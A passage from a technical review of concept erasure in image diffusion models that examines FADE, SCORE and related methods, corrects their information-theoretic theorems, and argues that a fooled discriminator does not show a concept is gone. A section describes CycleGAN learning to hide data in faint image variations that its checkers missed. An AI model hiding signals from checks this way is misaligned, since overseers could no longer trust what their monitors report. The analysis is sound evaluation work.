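Cheng and colleagues' derivation takes the doubtful step of treating the squared gap as equal to log p(x|c) − log p(x) for each picture. The two agree only on average, over pictures that the original model draws for that prompt. A picture of a teapot is less likely given the prompt "airplane" than given an empty prompt, so its log ratio is negative, but its squared gap is positive. Minimising the gap therefore favours pictures for which the word "airplane" makes no difference, even over pictures that clearly show something else. Independence from the prompt is a weaker condition than their stated goal,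 which was for the probability of the concept to approach zero in every picture.

The main test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. After an edit, a classifier no longer recognised the erased style in 80 per cent of pictures, or the erased object in 81 per cent. The paper's text defines this score the other way round, but its tables count higher values as better. Erased Stable Diffusion removed more, scoring 99 per cent for styles and 92 per cent for objects. But when it erased an object, the classifier recognised the other objects only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the new method. These differences are roughly what one would expect from the two methods' targets, although the methods also differ in other ways.

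Of the eleven methods tested, Cheng and colleagues' produced the pictures with the best quality score. SalUn, which trains again on the concepts it is meant to keep, had a higher overall accuracy, at 93 per cent to their 89. When Cheng and colleagues erased six styles one after another, the first stayed erased throughout, but accuracy on the concepts they wanted to keep fell from 91 to 67 per cent.

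### The edited model's own score as evidence

These methods take their training targets mainly from the original model. A tester might instead look for evidence of removal by applying the built-in classifier to the edited model, measuring how much that model's prompted and unprompted predictions differ. This evidence is problematic because editing the model also changes the classifier.

The table continues the example in which the original model draws an airplane in 90 per cent of pictures when asked for one and in 1 per cent when given no prompt. It assumes that the pictures are otherwise the same and that all the probabilities are exact. The information is calculated for a prompt chosen by a fair coin, either the airplane prompt or the empty one.

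| Model | Airplanes with airplane prompt | Airplanes with empty prompt | Model's own score for an airplane picture (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 6.5 | 0.72 |
| Edit that ignores the word | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Edit that ignores the word and draws more airplanes | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Edit that reaches Erased Stable Diffusion's target | 0.001% | 1% | −9.8 | 0.005 |

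Both edits that ignore the word have a gap of exactly zero, although one of them draws an airplane in 30 per cent of its pictures. The last model almost never draws an airplane when asked, yet its information is higher, because an airplane now shows that the prompt was empty. The measure would rank it below the model that still draws airplanes all the time. With exact probabilities, the model's own score is the best classifier for telling the two prompts apart, so a poor choice of classifier does not explain this ranking.

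Something similar happens in practice when an edit changes only how the model responds to words. Gandikota and colleagues compared editing the cross-attention layers with editing the other layers, using test prompts that do not explicitly mention nudity. For prompts in the sexual category, automatic detectors flagged 35 per cent of the original model's pictures. At the same edit strength, they flagged 23 per cent after the cross-attention edit and 12 per cent after the edit to the other layers.

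An earlier method, Safe Self-Distillation, trains the edited model to shrink its own gap by pulling its prompted prediction towards its unprompted one. Cheng and colleagues point out that both the unprompted prediction and the model's ability to recognise the concept change during training. In their tests, the model's performance on other concepts fell quickly with longer training. They also used Safe Self-Distillation to erase an "abstractionism" style. The classifier at first recognised the style in none of the pictures, but after eight rounds of further training on a random selection of other images, it did so in 77 per cent. With their own method, the figure rose only from 3 to 14 per cent. However, SalUn, which doesn't use the self-matching objective, also lost most of its effect, so the objective alone may not explain the recovery.

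Using the frozen original as the classifier avoids part of the problem. In the example, it gives any airplane picture a score of 6.5 bits, whichever model generated it. But the tester has to look at the scores of individual pictures, not just their average. The original gives pictures without an airplane −3.3 bits, so the model that generates airplanes 30 per cent of the time averages −0.4 bits, which could be mistaken for successful removal. Counting the pictures with positive scores would give the correct 30 per cent.

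## What do the published guarantees based on this measure prove?

Unlike the methods in the previous section, which take their classifier from a generative model, FADE (Fu and colleagues, July 2025) trains a separate one. This discriminator learns to tell from a picture whether the prompt asked for the concept, while the generative model learns to produce pictures that fool it. Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the outcome of this adversarial training to zero mutual information. Two months later, *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also led by Fu and Ren, presented a similar method called SCORE, with many more theorems. (A video method from October 2026, *Frame-Aware Diffusion-Transformer-based Multi-Concept Erasure for Video Unlearning*, is also called FADE.) Both 2025 papers describe their results as guarantees, so the theorems' exact assumptions matter.

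### How FADE trains the model

Training uses pairs of prompts like those in the airplane test, and the model generates a picture for each prompt. Write P₁ for the distribution of pictures from airplane prompts, P₀ for the distribution from neutral prompts, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that picture x came from an airplane prompt. The discriminator adjusts its weights to lower

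L_D = −E₁[log D(x)] − E₀[log(1 − D(x))],

where E₁ and E₀ are averages over P₁ and P₀. For a fair coin this is twice the cross-entropy loss. The generative model adjusts its own weights to lower the removal loss,

L_rem = −E₁[log(1 − D(x))],

which is small when the discriminator attributes pictures from airplane prompts to neutral ones.

A second term, the preservation loss, keeps the early denoising steps close to the original model's, because Fu and colleagues expect the concept to appear in later steps. They also concentrate the edit on the weights that most affect the concept, many of them in the cross-attention layers.

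The discriminator first trains alone on the model's initial pictures. Then both networks train together, with learning rates that should keep the discriminator near its best performance against the current model. Because the discriminator has only one concept to detect, Fu and colleagues use a fairly small image network or a classifier built on CLIP (a network that scores how well a picture matches a text). They stop when the discriminator returns about 0.5 for both kinds of prompt on a separate validation set, and also check sample pictures. Erasing one concept from Stable Diffusion takes about two hours on a single high-end processor.

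### What the theorem proves

Under Theorem 5.1 in the FADE paper, the mutual information I(C;X) is zero if the removal loss against a Bayes-optimal discriminator for the edited model is log 2, or 1 bit. If any information remains, some discriminator can achieve a better loss than chance.

The argument adapts one from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced this kind of contest to train image generators. The discriminator tries to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. The paper shows that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator's objective equals a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and generated pictures, so it is lowest only when the two distributions are identical. When C is a fair coin, this divergence equals I(C;X).

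FADE's removal loss has a slightly different form, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommend because it speeds up early training, so the theorem needs its own proof. The Bayes-optimal discriminator returns P₁(x) / [P₁(x) + P₀(x)]. Putting this into the removal loss, in bits, gives

L_rem = E₁[log₂((P₁(x) + P₀(x)) / P₀(x))].

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Replacing P₁ + P₀ by 2√(P₁P₀) therefore gives

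L_rem ≥ 1 + ½ E₁[log₂(P₁(x) / P₀(x))] = 1 + ½ KL(P₁‖P₀).

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a removal loss of exactly 1 bit implies independence. Fu and colleagues' proof sketch omits this inequality, but their conclusion is correct.

The inequality also gives a result for imperfect edits. The mutual information is the smallest value that ½ KL(P₁‖Q) + ½ KL(P₀‖Q) can take for any distribution Q. Choosing Q = P₀ shows that I(C;X) is at most ½ KL(P₁‖P₀), and therefore

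I(C;X) ≤ L_rem − 1.

A removal loss of 1.01 bits against the Bayes-optimal discriminator would prove that at most 0.01 bits remain. Testers want this kind of upper limit, but an ordinary classifier's loss cannot provide it.

For example, suppose an edited model draws an airplane for 20 per cent of airplane prompts and 1 per cent of neutral prompts, and the pictures are otherwise the same. The Bayes-optimal discriminator returns 0.95 for pictures with an airplane and 0.45 for the rest. The removal loss is 1.56 bits, so the information is at most 0.56 bits, though its true value is 0.083 bits.

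P₁ and P₀ depend on the sampling settings as well as the weights. Fu and colleagues train with a guidance factor of around 2. Independence at that setting does not prove independence at a higher one, such as the 7.5 used in Gandikota and colleagues' nudity tests.

### What happens with a weaker discriminator

The theorem holds only for the Bayes-optimal discriminator, which nobody has for a real image model. If a discriminator returns 0.5 for every picture, the removal loss is 1 bit whatever the model generates, so even the unedited model would pass. If it always returns 0.3, the removal loss is 0.51 bits, which is below the value the theorem treats as the optimum. With a trained discriminator, the removal loss therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. The discriminator's own loss is more useful because it still gives a lower bound.

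Fu and colleagues acknowledge that no real discriminator has unlimited capacity, but argue that training a sufficiently expressive one approximates the ideal. They also say that removal may be incomplete if the discriminator is weak or the concept very abstract, and that the model might still produce the concept in a form the discriminator never encountered. They do not show how expressive the discriminator must be, or how a tester could check that it is expressive enough.

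The stated reason for using a small discriminator, that recognising one concept may be easy, also conflicts with what the theorem requires. The theorem needs a Bayes-optimal discriminator, which has to pick up every difference between the two groups of pictures, including a slight change of tint. A good airplane detector would do no better than chance once the airplanes disappeared, even if other traces of the prompt remained. A developer who only wants to get rid of airplanes might not mind, but the result would then be weak evidence about mutual information.

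The same gap affects the 55 per cent claim discussed earlier, which holds only if every possible classifier is this weak. A limit on the accuracy of one family of classifiers bounds a smaller quantity than the total variation distance, which Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, call the neural net distance:

d_F = the largest value of |E₁[D(x)] − E₀[D(x)]| for any D in the family F.

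A classifier that guesses "airplane prompt" with probability D(x) is right with probability ½ + ½(E₁[D(x)] − E₀[D(x)]). If no classifier in F is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D, then d_F is at most 0.1.

Arora and colleagues prove that this distance can be almost zero for distributions that are very far apart. If a fixed collection of pictures drawn from a distribution is large enough, then almost certainly no discriminator with p weights can distinguish it from the full distribution by more than ε. The required size grows roughly as p/ε². An edited model could therefore answer neutral prompts with new pictures from the full distribution and airplane prompts with pictures from such a collection. Every discriminator with p weights would be close to chance, but anyone with a copy of the collection could identify the prompt nearly every time.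 The total variation distance would be about 1, and the information would be about 1 bit. More training pictures would not help the discriminator, because it is limited by its size.

A real edit is unlikely to end up like this. For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, the collection would need about a hundred million pictures. Still, the example shows that limiting the discriminator's accuracy does not by itself limit the total variation distance.

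Even a valid limit of 0.1 would be fairly weak, because it would allow an airplane in one out of ten pictures for airplane prompts if neutral prompts never produced one. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require that no classifier exceed 50.5 per cent accuracy. Measuring one classifier's accuracy to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 38,000 pictures.

### What the experiments measured

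Fu and colleagues tested FADE on Stable Diffusion with 50 prompts for each erased concept. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which an automatic detector still found the concept. ANT, a competing method, steers the denoising process away from the concept.

| Erased concepts | Original model | Erased Stable Diffusion | ANT | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten object classes | 99.1 | 15.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
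| Ten celebrities | 98.7 | 18.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Five explicit-content terms | 95.0 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Five artistic styles | 97.5 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

These are strong results, and another experiment suggests the discriminator contributed to them. When Fu and colleagues replaced the adversarial training with a simple loss that pulled the two kinds of picture together, the detection rate rose from 0 to 7.8 per cent for objects and from 0.4 to 12.5 per cent for celebrities.

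The table is evidence for claim (b), that the concept no longer appears, but only for the tested prompts. It does not measure I(C;X). An edited model that returned a plain grey square for every airplane prompt would score 0 per cent in the table, yet its pictures would still contain the full bit of information about the prompt.

In a milder case, Fu and colleagues erased all ten object classes from one model. The average detection rate was 1.1 per cent, which they attribute partly to the detector's mistakes, since a "cat" prompt sometimes produced a dog. If neutral prompts produce dogs less often, the dog pictures still carry information about the prompt. Dogs were also among the ten classes the edit was supposed to remove.

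Fu and colleagues argue that independence implies the absence of the concept. They reason that if the two distributions match, the concept appears equally often for both kinds of prompt, and that for a well-chosen neutral prompt this rate should be close to zero. The first step is correct, but the second depends on how the edited model responds to neutral prompts. Training may have changed that response, so a tester would also have to measure how often the concept appears for neutral prompts.

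### SCORE's correct results

SCORE uses the same kind of contest, but its loss also falls when the discriminator attributes a neutral picture to a concept prompt. The generative model could therefore lower the loss by adding airplanes to its neutral pictures, although a separate term discourages this by keeping its denoising for neutral prompts close to the original model's.

Theorem 3.2 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* gives an upper bound on the information in terms of the Bayes-optimal discriminator D*:

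I(C;X) ≤ 1 − E[h(D*(X))].

As before, h is the entropy of a yes-or-no label. The theorem is correct, and its two sides are equal when the two labels are equally likely. D*(x) is the true posterior, so the average of h(D*(X)) is the remaining uncertainty H(C|X). As with FADE, the result no longer holds if D* is replaced with a trained discriminator. For example, a discriminator that returns 0.5 for every input would make the right-hand side zero.

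A later result, Lemma 4.15, covers approximate independence. It states that if the total variation distance is at most ε, the information is at most ε log(2/ε). This is true, but the proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance in terms of KL divergence, and the lemma requires a bound in the other direction. The relation between Bayes error and information gives a simpler and tighter bound of ε bits. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 bits instead of 0.43.

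According to Theorem 3.4, which cites standard results on adversarial training, training converges to independence if the discriminator is optimal at every step. Those results also assume that the generator can adjust its output distribution directly. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence under that assumption, but they point out that a real network can only adjust its weights, and they have no guarantee for that case. Arora and colleagues add that ordinary training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists.

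### A bound that runs the wrong way

Theorem 4.2 is meant to turn the Bayes error e* into an upper limit on the remaining information:

I(C;X) ≤ log(1 / (1 − 2e*)).

The formula contradicts the accompanying explanation that the information vanishes as the error approaches one half. The limit it gives is zero when the error is zero, even though the pictures then reveal the prompt completely, and it grows without bound as the error approaches one half.

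| Bayes error | Possible information (bits) | Limit from Theorem 4.2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 to 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | infinite |

The proof contains two mistakes. It starts correctly from Fano's inequality, which, as *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) notes, gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, H(C|X) ≤ h(e*). Subtracting this from the concept's 1 bit of entropy gives a lower bound on the information, I(C;X) ≥ 1 − h(e*), but the proof writes ≤. The final step also drops a term of log 2. With that term restored, the upper bound would be log(2 / (1 − 2e*)), which is never below 1 bit and so excludes nothing.

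The corrected theorem is the two-sided inequality given earlier, 1 − h(e*) ≤ I(C;X) ≤ 1 − 2e*. The upper bound does what Theorem 4.2 was supposed to do, and falls to zero as the Bayes error e* approaches one half. A tester still can't replace e* in the upper bound with the error of a trained classifier. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, find that Fano's bound holds for both the Bayes error and the error of other classifiers, while the upper bound can fail for a classifier that is not Bayes-optimal.

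### From the tested prompts to all prompts

The broadest claim, Lemma 3.3, is that if I(C;X) is zero, it stays zero for any distribution of adversarial prompts, meaning prompts designed to bring the concept back. The proof treats the pictures from these prompts as samples from the same distributions as the test pictures, P(X|C=1) and P(X|C=0). But the model generates each picture from the prompt, and C is only a label for that prompt. P(X|C=1) is an average over the airplane prompts in the test, and different prompts produce different averages.

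As a counterexample, suppose every airplane prompt in the test contains the word "airplane", and the edit makes the model ignore that word. "An airplane in the sky" then gives the same pictures as "the sky", so I(C;X) is zero. But the prompt "a jet taking off from a runway" still produces an airplane every time, while "a runway" never does. For this pair of prompts, I(C;X) is 1 bit.

The lemma can fail even without new prompts. Suppose each airplane prompt gives the same pictures as its neutral partner, and the test uses an airport pair and a sky pair equally often. Someone who takes the airplane prompt from the airport pair and the neutral prompt from the sky pair can tell from the background alone which prompt produced a picture.

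A correct version needs a condition on individual prompts. If every concept prompt in a set gives exactly the same distribution of pictures as its neutral partner, the tester can learn nothing about the coin toss from the pictures, however often they use each pair. An approximate version covers changes in the prompts. If the distance between P₁ and P₀ is ε in the test, and the new distributions of concept and neutral prompts differ from the tested ones by total variation distances δ₁ and δ₀, the distance between the new picture distributions is at most ε + δ₁ + δ₀. If none of the new concept prompts occurred in the test, δ₁ is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because the distance can never exceed 1.

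In the paper's own experiments, 2.3 per cent of adversarial prompts succeeded against SCORE, compared with 18.5 per cent against ANT. Its limitations section acknowledges that new paraphrases or combinations of concepts may still bring out traces. The edited model may not have reached exact independence, in which case the lemma did not apply. But exact independence is out of reach in practice, and the lemma gives no guarantee for a model that comes close. Results for other methods can vary far more between sets of prompts. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) found that a method that steers sampling away from nudity still produced it in 14 per cent of pictures for one set of prompts and 86 per cent for another.

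Theorem 4.12 extends the lemma to attackers who can adapt their prompts to earlier results. It gives an upper bound on the chance of success that shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. This bound cannot hold in general, because an attacker can always ignore the later attempts, so extra attempts never reduce the best chance of success and usually increase it. If each attempt independently succeeded with probability 2.3 per cent, thirty attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. It is true, however, that if every prompt the attacker uses gives pictures that are independent of the label, any number of those pictures taken together are also independent of the label.

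Two other theorems, both false, deal with combinations of concepts. Theorem 4.6 states that an erased concept stays erased when the prompt also contains an unrelated concept, and Theorem 4.18 states that erasing several concepts separately removes all information about them jointly. Suppose the tester tosses one coin to decide whether the prompt names a cat and another to decide whether it names a dog. The edited model never draws either animal, but it gives the picture a warm tint if the prompt names exactly one of them and a cool tint otherwise. The tint alone doesn't reveal whether the prompt named a cat, or whether it named a dog. But someone who knows that the prompt named a dog can tell from the tint whether it also named a cat, which contradicts Theorem 4.6. The tint also contains 1 bit of information about the pair, which contradicts Theorem 4.18.

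The correct formula for two concepts is

I(C₁,C₂;X) = I(C₁;X) + I(C₂;X|C₁),

so after checking the first concept, the tester has to check the second one separately among prompts that name the first and prompts that don't.

### The error of a family and the Bayes error

The theorems so far use the Bayes error, which a tester can't observe. Theorem 4.10 is supposed to supply it from the error rate ê that a trained discriminator makes on its n training pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ,

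|e* − ê| ≤ O(√((VC + log(1/δ)) / n)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The paper concludes that if the discriminator's error is about 0.5, the Bayes error is probably also about 0.5, so very little information remains.

The standard result behind this formula compares a classifier's error rate on the sample with its error rate on new pictures from the same distribution. It doesn't compare the classifier with the best possible one. For example, classifiers that compare a picture's average brightness with a threshold form a family with VC dimension 2. If one group of pictures shows airplanes and the other shows birds, with the same range of brightness, the error of these classifiers on a million pictures will be very close to 0.5. The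 formula would put the Bayes error within a fraction of a percentage point of 0.5, up to a constant factor, although the true Bayes error is zero.

The missing quantity is the difference between the lowest error in the family and the Bayes error, which *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) calls the approximation error. A larger family reduces this error, but also makes the error on the sample a less reliable guide to the error on new pictures. Allowing every possible classifier doesn't solve the problem, because when the VC dimension is infinite, no useful guarantee of closeness to the Bayes error can hold for all distributions (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995).

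The corrected theorem has only one side. Since no classifier can do better than the Bayes error,

e* ≤ ê + O(√((VC + log(1/δ)) / n)).

A low error on enough pictures therefore proves that the Bayes error is low and that information about the prompt remains. A high error proves nothing about the Bayes error, but it can support the claim that no classifier in the family does much better on new pictures, provided that training found the classifier with the lowest error on the sample. Supporting that claim takes a lot of data. If the VC dimension is a million, which is modest for an image network, reducing the square root to 0.01 requires about ten billion pictures.

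SCORE's argument for removal needs both of these theorems. The first relates the trained discriminator's error to the Bayes error, and the second relates the Bayes error to the information. In the corrected versions, when the discriminator performs at chance, the Bayes error can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the information can be anywhere from the full bit to none. Zhu describes SCORE's bound as a training objective rather than a measurement on a finished model. The mistakes matter less for a training objective, since it can work well without a valid proof, and the low detection rates suggest that SCORE's does.

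## Why does a fooled classifier not show that the information is gone?

FADE stops training once its discriminator can no longer tell airplane prompts from neutral ones. Seven years earlier, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had tested this kind of evidence on text. They trained networks to hide facts about people who wrote Twitter messages from a discriminator. The discriminator's accuracy ended up close to chance, but a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same data, beat chance in every case.

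### The experiment

Each network contained an encoder, which read a tweet word by word and turned it into a list of numbers. A small classifier then used the list for a main task. In one version it guessed whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and in another whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg had deleted the emojis and user names beforehand. The race, gender or age of the tweet's author corresponds to the concept label C, and the list of numbers to the output X. The race labels came from an earlier project that had predicted them from each author's location and choice of words. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

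Elazar and Goldberg trained a discriminator to predict the attribute from the encoder's list. The encoder received the same training signal with the sign reversed, so it learned to make the attribute harder to predict while still serving the main task. For race, they trained on 166,000 tweets and measured accuracy on another 10,000. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its lists.

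With emojis as the main task and race as the hidden attribute, the discriminator's accuracy had fallen to 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data, but the fresh classifier reached 56.0 per cent on the same test tweets. It reached 59.7 per cent in a further check with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy for all four combinations, with and without adversarial training of the encoder.

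| Main task and hidden attribute | Without adversarial training (%) | With adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The sampling error with 10,000 test tweets is about one percentage point, too small to explain these results. An accuracy of 63.1 per cent means that the total variation distance is at least 0.26 and that the lists contain at least 0.05 bits about race. In the gender case, adversarial training reduced the fresh classifier's margin over chance by only 1.6 points, from 10.1 to 8.5, although the discriminator's accuracy was close to 50 per cent.

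Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it was trained on. They trained new classifiers on nine tenths of those tweets and tested them on the remaining tenth. Accuracy was between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent, so plenty of information remained even in the encoder's own training tweets. Rare words seem to be part of the reason. The tweets that at least nine out of ten new classifiers labelled correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers disagreed, and the encoder may have had too few examples of those words to learn to remove the information they carry.

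Another reason is probably that the discriminator has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, in whatever direction confuses the discriminator at that moment. A fresh classifier trains on a fixed encoder and can take as long as it needs. The discriminator's final accuracy therefore reflects how well it was keeping up with the encoder when training stopped, not how much information was left.

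### Stronger discriminators

Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove more of the information by using larger discriminators, giving the discriminator's signal more weight, and training the encoder against several discriminators at once. In the emoji and race case, the fresh classifier's accuracy was slightly higher with each of the five larger discriminators (56.2 to 58.1 per cent) than with the original. Tripling the weight raised the classifier's accuracy to 60.2 per cent, and at five times the weight the network no longer learned the main task.

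Using two discriminators left the fresh classifier at 57.4 per cent, a worse result than with one, and using five lowered it to 54.8 per cent. With ten, the main task again failed. Most of the changes helped for gender and age, but the best settings still left the fresh classifier at 54.1 per cent for gender and 53.2 per cent for age, and the best setting differed between the two. Restarting the discriminator at intervals, giving it a head start and adding layers brought no further improvement.

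Elazar and Goldberg also made the attribute correlate with the main task, so that 80 per cent of the positive tweets came from one group and 80 per cent of the negative tweets from the other. They kept the fresh classifier's own data balanced so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the emoji. Its accuracy was 60.6 per cent after ordinary adversarial training, between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent with a larger discriminator, and 58.6 per cent with five discriminators. Erasure may well run into the same difficulty, since airplanes appear with skies and runways that the developer wants to keep.

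### Replications and later methods

The gender and age results mostly did not hold on other collections of text. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), with Elazar as a co-author, repeated those experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, with no author appearing in both the training and the test data. Their fresh classifier still beat chance on held-out tweets from the same collection, with about 53.5 per cent accuracy for both attributes. On other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, its accuracy did not differ significantly from chance in six out of eight comparisons. The same was true of most comparisons for an encoder without adversarial training, so the classifiers had mostly learned patterns peculiar to one collection.

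Barrett and colleagues did not retest the race results, which had the largest effect. They also describe their findings as separate from the main 2018 conclusion that adversarial training does not always remove the information. A correlation that exists only in one collection is still information about the label in that collection, and the discriminator had missed it. Their results do show that a leak measured on one set of inputs may not exist on another. Conversely, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that an edit that removes every linear trace of a concept from one sample does not necessarily do so for unseen data. In an erasure test, new pictures are easy to generate, but if they all come from the same few hundred prompts, the classifier may learn the peculiarities of those prompts, so it makes sense to keep some prompts out of its training.

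Recent work with larger language models has found the same weakness in newer methods. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared five earlier methods of removing race or gender from a model's internal representations, including one based on adversarial training. They trained several kinds of non-linear classifier on the altered representations and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. For a BERT model fine-tuned on the main task, that accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance after even the best of the earlier methods.

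Their own method, Obliviator, brought the classifiers close to chance. It minimises a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC, which adds up the squared correlations between functions of the representation and functions of the label. With suitable functions, HSIC computed over the full distribution is zero only if the representation and label are independent, but training uses an estimate from a finite sample. Akbari and colleagues explain that if the functions were unrestricted, a very complicated function could always be found that fits the sample, even if representation and label were unrelated. They therefore assume that any real dependence is smooth.

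Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (October 2026) report in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that even more of the useful content survives at the same level of removal. They prove that a representation is perfectly protected if it is independent of the concept and a decoder can reconstruct the original from it when given the concept. But the theorem assumes independence, and the new part of the result is about how much other content survives. They acknowledge that training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to reach independence, and like everyone else they check their results with newly trained classifiers.

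### Signals hidden in pictures

All these experiments looked for information inside a network. Generated pictures can also contain hidden information, as Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They used CycleGAN, a system of two image generators, one to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs. Discriminators checked that each result looked like a real map or a real photograph, and another loss required the photograph rebuilt from the map to match the original.

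The photographs reconstructed from the maps were almost identical to the originals, even though a street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the dots came back in the right places. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked empty. The map generator had learned to store the missing details in these variations, and the other generator had learned to recover them.

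Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and so did saving the map as an ordinary JPEG. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the picture, did little harm, so most of the hidden information had to be in the finest detail. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) dealt with the same problem in artificial microscope images of cell nuclei made with CycleGAN. A filter that removes fine detail made those images more useful for training other networks.

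CycleGAN hid information because its training rewarded a perfect round trip. FADE's training has no such reward, but it also doesn't penalise a faint trace that the discriminator misses, and its preservation loss favours staying close to the original model. Testers should therefore be careful about how they prepare the pictures. Many image classifiers work on reduced or compressed copies, and compression alone would have destroyed the information hidden in CycleGAN's images.

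People can also hide signals on purpose, and much more thoroughly. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) mark pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 by using a secret key to choose the starting noise. The key holder can read 512 bits from a picture even after attempts to remove the mark, and up to 2,500 bits if nobody has tried. Without the key, no efficient program should be able to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. According to *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), which introduced the underlying technique, this holds even for someone who has seen many marked outputs.

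A developer who applied such a mark only after airplane prompts would have a working version of the earlier example with pseudorandom noise. The mark's secrecy depends on an unproved assumption. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), the assumption is that "learning parity with noise" is hard. This is the task of working out a secret string of bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong. Particular versions may be weaker than intended. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) cites an attack on one family of these codes that appeared at a security conference in August 2026.

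### Why no sample can rule it out

Without further assumptions, testing with more pictures and better classifiers can't determine whether the information is gone. This limit isn't specific to neural networks.

Suppose a model can produce 2⁶⁴ equally likely pictures, as many as there are values of a 64-bit random seed. The tester collects 100,000 pictures with their labels. In one possible world, the prompt has no effect on the picture, so the labels are coin tosses, the information is zero, and the Bayes error is one half.

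In another hypothetical case, someone tosses a coin once for every possible picture and records the result as 0 or 1 in a table. The model produces only pictures marked 1 after airplane prompts and only pictures marked 0 after neutral ones. Anyone with the table can tell from a picture which kind of prompt produced it. The picture carries 1 bit of information about the kind of prompt, apart from a negligible correction, and the Bayes error is zero.

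The tester can tell the two worlds apart only if a picture turns up more than once. With the table, both copies must have the same label, while with plain coin tosses their labels differ half the time. But 100,000 pictures form about 5 billion pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, so the chance of any repeat is about 3 in 10 billion. Without a repeat, the labels are 100,000 independent coin tosses in both worlds, and any analysis of the data gives the same results in both. The tester would need about 6 billion pictures to expect even one repeat.

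This rules out any useful upper limit on I(C;X) that comes from samples alone. If a method's limit is correct at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution, then in the world with the table it must be about 1 bit at least 95 per cent of the time. Since the data look the same when the prompt has no effect, the limit must also be about 1 bit at least 95 per cent of the time (less 3 in 10 billion) in that case. Such a limit adds nothing, because the tester already knew that a fair coin has only 1 bit of information.

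A textbook theorem states the same thing for the Bayes error. For any number of samples n, any method of estimating the Bayes error e* and any positive ε, there is a distribution for which the estimate ê satisfies

E|ê − e*| ≥ ¼ − ε.

The proof uses the two worlds. The Bayes error is ½ in one and 0 in the other, and any given estimate is wrong by at least ¼ on average across the two, because

½ |ê − ½| + ½ |ê − 0| ≥ ¼.

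The ε accounts for the chance of a repeated picture, which can be made as small as one likes by increasing the number of possible pictures. The Bayes error is always between 0 and ½, so a tester who always answers 0.25 is off by at most ¼ without looking at any pictures. No method that uses the pictures can guarantee a smaller error.

More data doesn't help in general either. Some classifiers approach the Bayes error as the sample grows, but Devroye and Lugosi note that for any such method there are distributions for which convergence is arbitrarily slow. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) traces this to the approximation error, which shrinks as the family of classifiers grows, but not at a rate that can be guaranteed for all distributions.

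The argument covers only methods that work from samples. A tester who can also examine the network's weights has more evidence, though it is hard to see how anyone would compute the information from them.

### What assumptions can buy

No one expects an edited image model to follow a random table with 2⁶⁴ entries. If similar pictures usually have similar chances of coming from an airplane prompt, a sample does reveal something about pictures outside it. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) proves that one estimator of the Bayes error converges under a smoothness assumption of this kind, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to

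N^(−2γ/(γ+d)),

where N is the sample size, d is the number of dimensions and γ describes how smooth the distributions are. With γ = 1 and ten dimensions, halving the typical error takes 2,048 times as many samples. With a hundred dimensions it takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many, and a small picture already has tens of thousands of pixels. Real pictures have far less freedom than their pixel count suggests, but the tester would have to assume how much less.

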